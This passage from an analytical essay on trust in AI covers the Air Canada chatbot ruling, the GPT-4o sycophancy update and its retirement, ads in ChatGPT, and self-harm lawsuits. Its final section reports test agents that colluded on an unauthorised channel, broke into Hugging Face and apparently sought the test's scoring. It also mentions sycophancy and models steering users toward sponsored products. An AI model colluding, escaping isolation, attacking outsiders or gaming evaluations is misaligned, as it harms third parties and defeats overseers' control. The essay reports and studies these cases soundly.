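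It is harder to say which countries trust AI too much. People in emerging economies are more willing to trust it, but they also report more training and knowledge, which are associated with more critical use. Their trust might be better founded than the wariness of Finns, or they might be overconfident about their knowledge. The survey can't settle this because it doesn't compare people's opinions with the accuracy of the systems they use.

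The risk to people who seek emotional support from AI may depend on how much they need it. Volpato and colleagues cite a study of people with social anxiety. Those with milder symptoms trusted AI less because of its inaccuracy, poor memory and shallow understanding of their situation. Those with more severe problems came to trust it because it seemed empathetic and didn't judge them. Warmth benefits someone who fears being judged, but it isn't evidence that the advice is sound, and these users may have the most to lose if the advice is bad.

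The same person can also trust AI too much in one case and too little in another. An employee might tell a pollster that AI is untrustworthy, refuse to use it to summarise a report, which it would have done well, and then copy an invented statistic from it just before a deadline. A campaign to raise or lower trust in AI generally would correct one of those mistakes but make the other more likely.

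To measure how common each mistake is, researchers would need to know whether particular answers were right and whether the people who received them believed them. The EBU and BBC already had thousands of answers that journalists had assessed. They could have measured both mistakes by showing a sample of these answers to ordinary readers and asking which they would accept and which they would check.

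## Incidents and lawsuits

Researchers who survey users or audit answers seldom find out what happened to anyone afterwards. Incidents and lawsuits fill part of that gap because they show how an answer affected particular people. But they are a very uneven sample, since few people go to court over a few hundred dollars and people whom a chatbot helped have no reason to sue.

### A promise about a refund

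In November 2022, Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario, and Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book flights from Vancouver at the airline's reduced rate for bereaved relatives. The site's chatbot told him that customers who had already travelled could apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's date. This was wrong, and the chatbot's reply linked to a page that ruled out applications after travel. Moffatt paid 1,630.36 Canadian dollars for two flights and applied within the 90 days, but the airline refused to refund the difference.

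In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small claims case before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, the airline argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, wrote that the airline was in effect treating the chatbot as a separate legal entity, which he called "a remarkable submission". Rivers held the airline responsible for everything on its website and ordered it to pay $812.02, including $650.88 in damages.

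Moffatt had to show that the airline owed its customer a duty of care and carelessly made a misleading statement, and that the customer lost money by reasonably relying on it. Air Canada replied that the correct rule was elsewhere on its website. Rivers answered that the airline hadn't explained why that page was more trustworthy than the chatbot, or why customers should have to check one against the other. Checking a chatbot's answers is still sensible, but Moffatt was entitled to compensation without having done so.

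The facts are unusually clear, because Moffatt kept a screenshot and an airline employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words". But the case is limited evidence about generative AI, because the chatbot may have followed a script. Air Canada told the tribunal nothing about how the chatbot worked, and the conversation took place before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

Moffatt's case mainly counts against the argument that nobody answers for harm done by software, since a company had to answer for it here. The circumstances made it easier to hold the company responsible, because it alone ran the chatbot, the false statement was on record, and the loss was a sum of money. Nothing suggests that the airline meant to mislead anyone, so it let Moffatt down but did not betray them.

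### An update that flattered its users

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's system prompt within two days and began restoring the previous version on 28 April.

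OpenAI had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes that this and several other changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward signal that had limited sycophancy. Automated tests before the release looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the tests that could block a release measured sycophancy. OpenAI trusted the users' approval over the testers' doubts, and later said this was "the wrong call".

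The sequence of events is probably accurate, since a company has little reason to invent an embarrassing story about itself. The explanation of the cause is less certain, because OpenAI presented it as an early assessment and outsiders can't repeat the training to check it.

The episode is relevant to opacity because even the model's makers failed to foresee the combined effect of their changes. Users in OpenAI's own trial liked the sycophantic version, as participants later did in experiments by Cheng and colleagues, but the company didn't recognise the danger. It is doubtful that OpenAI betrayed anyone with the update, since it says it didn't intend the effect and withdrew the update quickly. Its account doesn't include how many people acted on the model's encouragement in the meantime.

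### Losing GPT-4o

On 7 August 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT for most users. Users protested under the hashtag #keep4o, and within days the company brought the model back for paying customers. It retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT for good in February 2026, after two weeks' notice. OpenAI (2026) said that newer models offered more warmth and more ways to adjust their style, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. Even 0.1% would be 400,000 people if 400 million used ChatGPT on a given day.

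Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, analysed 1,482 English posts from the first nine days of the protest. About 27% expressed emotional attachment to the model, and 13% described depending on it for work or similar tasks. One user mourned a companion called Hugh and wished for "a chance to say goodbye". *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) collected similar comments in Japanese and English, including one from a Japanese user who had cried all morning. Some of the English-speaking users it quotes complained only about the new model's performance.

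The protesters accused OpenAI of betrayal, and sometimes its chief executive, Sam Altman, by name. One asked others not to hate GPT-5, because it wasn't to blame for OpenAI's greed. This seems to conflict with Vanneste and Puranam's claim that people who see more agency in a system judge the system instead of its maker. These users believed GPT-4o had a soul but still blamed the company. The claim may hold when a chatbot gives bad advice but fail when the company takes the chatbot away, since users then see the chatbot as a fellow victim.

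Whether OpenAI betrayed users depends partly on what it led them to expect. On Hawley's account, a subscriber who had paid for a choice of models would have a stronger complaint than someone who had merely assumed that GPT-4o would always be available. Many protesters seem to have seen it that way. Of the posts that described the change as forced on users, 51.6% also appealed to rights or fair treatment, compared with 14.9% of posts that made little or no mention of lost choice. But the first group contained only 31 posts, and Lai treats the result as suggestive.

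Yiwen Wu (2026) covers the whole dispute in a larger study, *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*. Wu collected 61,846 posts from 6,270 accounts between August 2025 and March 2026 and used GPT-4o mini to sort them. Among posts with enough content to classify, the most common theme was how OpenAI had handled the controversy and whether users could trust it (15.3%), followed by experiences with GPT-4o (14.9%). Only 2.3% were mainly about alternatives. Among posts that gave a reason for keeping the model, 37% mentioned trust, emotional support or the continuity of a relationship.

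People who post under a campaign's hashtag are likely to be the most upset, and these accounts posted about ten times each on average. The studies show that some GPT-4o users felt bereaved and betrayed, but not what share did.

Users also called the newer models cold and robotic. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) tested such claims and, as its title indicates, concluded that empathy was not what had changed. OpenAI had asked clinicians to compare GPT-4o's replies with those of an updated GPT-5 in difficult conversations. Its *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that the newer model gave 39% fewer undesirable replies about severe mental illness, 52% fewer about self-harm and 42% fewer where users seemed to rely on it emotionally.

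By this measure, the model that people confided in was the less trustworthy one. But the measure is OpenAI's own, and it counts encouraging an exclusive attachment as a fault, a standard some of the protesters would reject. The clinicians also agreed on whether a reply was desirable only 71–77% of the time.

### Advertisements beside the answer

Schneier's warning that a chatbot could be a double agent became more pressing when companies began to put advertisements in chatbots. Reports emerged in December 2025 that OpenAI's models might give priority to sponsored content, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI finally pulls trigger on ChatGPT ads after monthslong delay*. The next month, OpenAI published its advertising principles in *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026). It promised that "Ads do not influence the answers ChatGPT gives you", that ads would be separate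 and clearly labelled, and that it would never sell users' data to advertisers. It also said that no ads would appear near topics such as health or politics during the test.

OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in the United States in February, on the free and cheapest paid versions, and later extended the test to other countries. It matches ads to the topic of the conversation, the user's past chats and their earlier reactions to ads. In March, OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) reported "no impact on consumer trust metrics". This result shows only that users still trusted ChatGPT, as they probably would have even if ads had secretly influenced the answers.

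*Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) found that the major services with ads, including Google's and Microsoft's, also kept them visibly separate from answers, while Anthropic had pledged to carry none. It warns that researchers have already designed auctions in which advertisers would bid to influence the wording of the answer itself. Such influence would be much harder to disclose or audit than an ad in a labelled box.

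Outside studies of the live service have mostly examined who sees the ads. Communicate Online's *ChatGPT’s first Ads reveal who is seeing them* describes an audit that ran more than 127,000 conversations through 91 simulated accounts and collected 3,602 ads. Accounts that appeared to belong to lower-income people were more likely to receive ads, regardless of race. *Understanding the beginning of advertising on ChatGPT* (Friedler, Lurie and Metaxa, 2026) also discusses who sees these ads. If advertising distorted answers, poorer users might be harmed more.

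There is little evidence about the answers themselves. *Ads Inside AI Assistants* (2026), a study by the marketing site KampaignLab, reports that 88% of advertisers were not among the sources cited in the answer beside their ad. This fits OpenAI's promise, since advertisers who had bought influence would presumably want a mention. But it doesn't show whether payment helped the other 12% get cited.

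Laboratory tests show that models respond to advertising. *AI chatbot treatment recommendations are swayed by drug ads* (Shryock, 2026) reports a test of 12 models on 33 cases written by physicians. Adding a clearly labelled drug ad raised the share of answers that chose the advertised drug from 35% to 47.6%. A label may make human readers sceptical, but it evidently didn't make the models ignore the ad. OpenAI's rules should keep drug ads away from medical conversations, so the result isn't evidence that OpenAI has broken its promise about ChatGPT. It does suggest that the safest way to keep that promise is not to show the model the ad before it answers.

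Models also tend to go along with a business that wants to promote something. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) describes an experiment in which Wu and colleagues (a separate team from the #keep4o study) gently steered 23 models towards a sponsored flight that cost about twice as much as the alternative. Most of the models recommended it. *Just Ask for a Table* then tested whether users could protect themselves with any of four short requests. The most effective one cut the rate of sponsored recommendations by a factor of 47 on average in ten open-source models, and to zero in two OpenAI models. Such a request is easy to make, but users have to suspect they need it.

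None of these studies shows that advertisers have changed ChatGPT's live answers, but the experiments suggest that many models would comply if their operators asked. If OpenAI secretly broke its public promise, the company would be responsible for the betrayal.

### Suits over self-harm, delusion and dangerous advice

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in San Francisco in August 2025, four months after their 16-year-old son, Adam, died by suicide. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, they allege that ChatGPT, then running GPT-4o, discouraged him from turning to his family and helped him plan his death. In its formal answer that November, OpenAI denied causing his death. It said that he had shown signs of serious risk long before, that ChatGPT had urged him more than 100 times to seek help, and that he had broken the terms of use.

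Those 100 replies don't rule out what the parents allege, because a chatbot can repeatedly recommend a helpline and still say something dangerous at another time. The transcripts can largely settle what the chatbot wrote, but it is much harder to know what would have happened without it.

In *Helping people when they need it most*, OpenAI acknowledges that its systems had at times not behaved "as intended in sensitive situations", and lists safeguards in long conversations among the things to improve. This makes the kind of failure Adam Raine's parents describe more plausible, though it is not an admission about his case.

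The state of Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight other state attorneys general followed on 14 October. Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026) reports that the states accuse the company of presenting ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. They also allege that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wanted to work with the states on policies for the whole industry. By then it also faced more than a dozen private suits. No court had yet tested the states' allegations.

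The states' central accusation may be easier to prove than the Raines'. A court can compare what a company told the public with what its own tests showed, and it could find that OpenAI misled parents about safety without deciding that ChatGPT had caused any particular death. To trace a death to a conversation, a court would have to separate the conversation's effect from everything else in the person's life. The states' suits resemble Moffatt's, which was also about a false assurance.

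OpenAI has changed ChatGPT since the first suit. Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025) reported that the company planned to strengthen protections for teenagers, let users add trusted contacts, and send conversations that showed acute distress to models that reason before they answer. OpenAI said this work was already under way, so the lawsuit may not have caused the changes. The last measure, which OpenAI introduced to protect people like Adam Raine, angered some #keep4o users. They found that ChatGPT could switch models in the middle of an emotional conversation, and they experienced this as a breach of trust.

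It is hard to know how well the protections work. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that its latest models were over 95% reliable in long conversations it had chosen as likely to go wrong. If someone had 20 such conversations, each with an independent 5% chance of failure, the chance of at least one failure would be about 64%. Most people's conversations are far easier, but a person in a long crisis may have many hard ones. OpenAI has since worked on recognising danger that becomes clear only over time, which it still describes as a difficult, long-term challenge.

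### The missing denominator

People bring lawsuits when they believe a chatbot has done damage, so the number of suits can't show how common the damage is. For that, we would need to know how many people have similar conversations and what happens to them afterwards. OpenAI has published partial data on how many people have such conversations. Dataconomy's *OpenAI data reveals 0.15% of ChatGPT users express suicidal thoughts* (2025) reports that ChatGPT had passed 800 million weekly users, and the table applies OpenAI's percentages from October 2025 to that total.

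| Possible sign in a user's conversations | Share of weekly users | People per week |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1,200,000 |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1,200,000 |

The groups overlap, and OpenAI warned that its estimates might change materially. When a condition is rare, even a good detector raises many false alarms. Suppose a detector catches 90% of users who are planning suicide and wrongly flags one in 1,000 of the rest. If it flags 1,500 out of a million users, about 1,000 of those flags are false alarms. OpenAI gave no error rates with its figures, so outsiders can't tell how much false alarms affect them.

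Even an exact count of the people in distress who talk to ChatGPT would not show how many received a bad reply. OpenAI estimated that its improvements had led to a 65% drop in the rate of replies that fell short of its standards on self-harm, but it didn't publish the rate itself. That drop would be consistent with 12,000 people receiving such a reply in a week (1% of those 1.2 million) or with 120,000 (10%).

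The figures also don't measure ChatGPT's effect on suicide. Worldwide, roughly 9 people in 100,000 die by suicide each year. At that rate, about 72,000 of 800 million users would die by suicide in a year even if ChatGPT had no effect, and some of them would have discussed their plans with it. If ChatGPT raised the risk by 1%, it would cause about 720 additional deaths a year, and if it lowered the risk by 1%, it would prevent about as many. There could be tragic transcripts in either case, and lawsuits would not mention the people ChatGPT had saved.

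OpenAI already tests updates on a small share of users before a general release, so it could check whether signs of distress become more or less common in that group over the following weeks. It would miss most of what happens outside the chat, but the comparison would be better evidence about causes than a count of troubled conversations.

Individual cases can still provide good evidence of cause when an injury follows quickly and directly from a chatbot's answer. If a chatbot recommends a dangerous dose and the user takes it that evening, the transcript and medical record may leave little doubt about the cause. Cause is harder to establish for delusions and suicides, which usually have longer and more complicated histories. A company can also have a duty to prevent a serious harm that is rare, particularly once it knows how the harm happens.

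### A victim who had trusted nobody

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models. METR (August 2026) investigated and found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had communicated on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. Their main motive seemed to be learning how the test was scored, more than stealing the answers.

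OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot". On 16 November, California sued the company, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026). METR's investigation leaves little doubt that the agents carried out the attack, but the court must decide whether OpenAI should have foreseen it.

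The agents' motive is less certain than their actions, because investigators have to infer it partly from what the agents write, which doesn't always reflect their actual reasoning. But an interest in the scoring would fit the reward-seeking that Højmark and colleagues found in o3.

This case differs from the others because Hugging Face had not relied on the agents for anything, so neither better-calibrated trust nor checking their answers would have protected it. Someone else's decision put it in danger, as it did the health insurer's customers. The agents also did not betray Hugging Face, because it had no relationship with them. If anyone misplaced their trust, it was OpenAI, which trusted the barriers around its own test.

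The break-in weakens the idea that people can avoid the risks of AI by declining to use it. A single case doesn't show how often agents escape such tests, because the public rarely hears about tests that end without incident. The lawsuit may help settle what a developer owes to people who never chose to depend on its systems. OpenAI could argue that nobody had seen an attack quite like this before, but it has called the attack a warning, so it would have difficulty making that argument about a second one.
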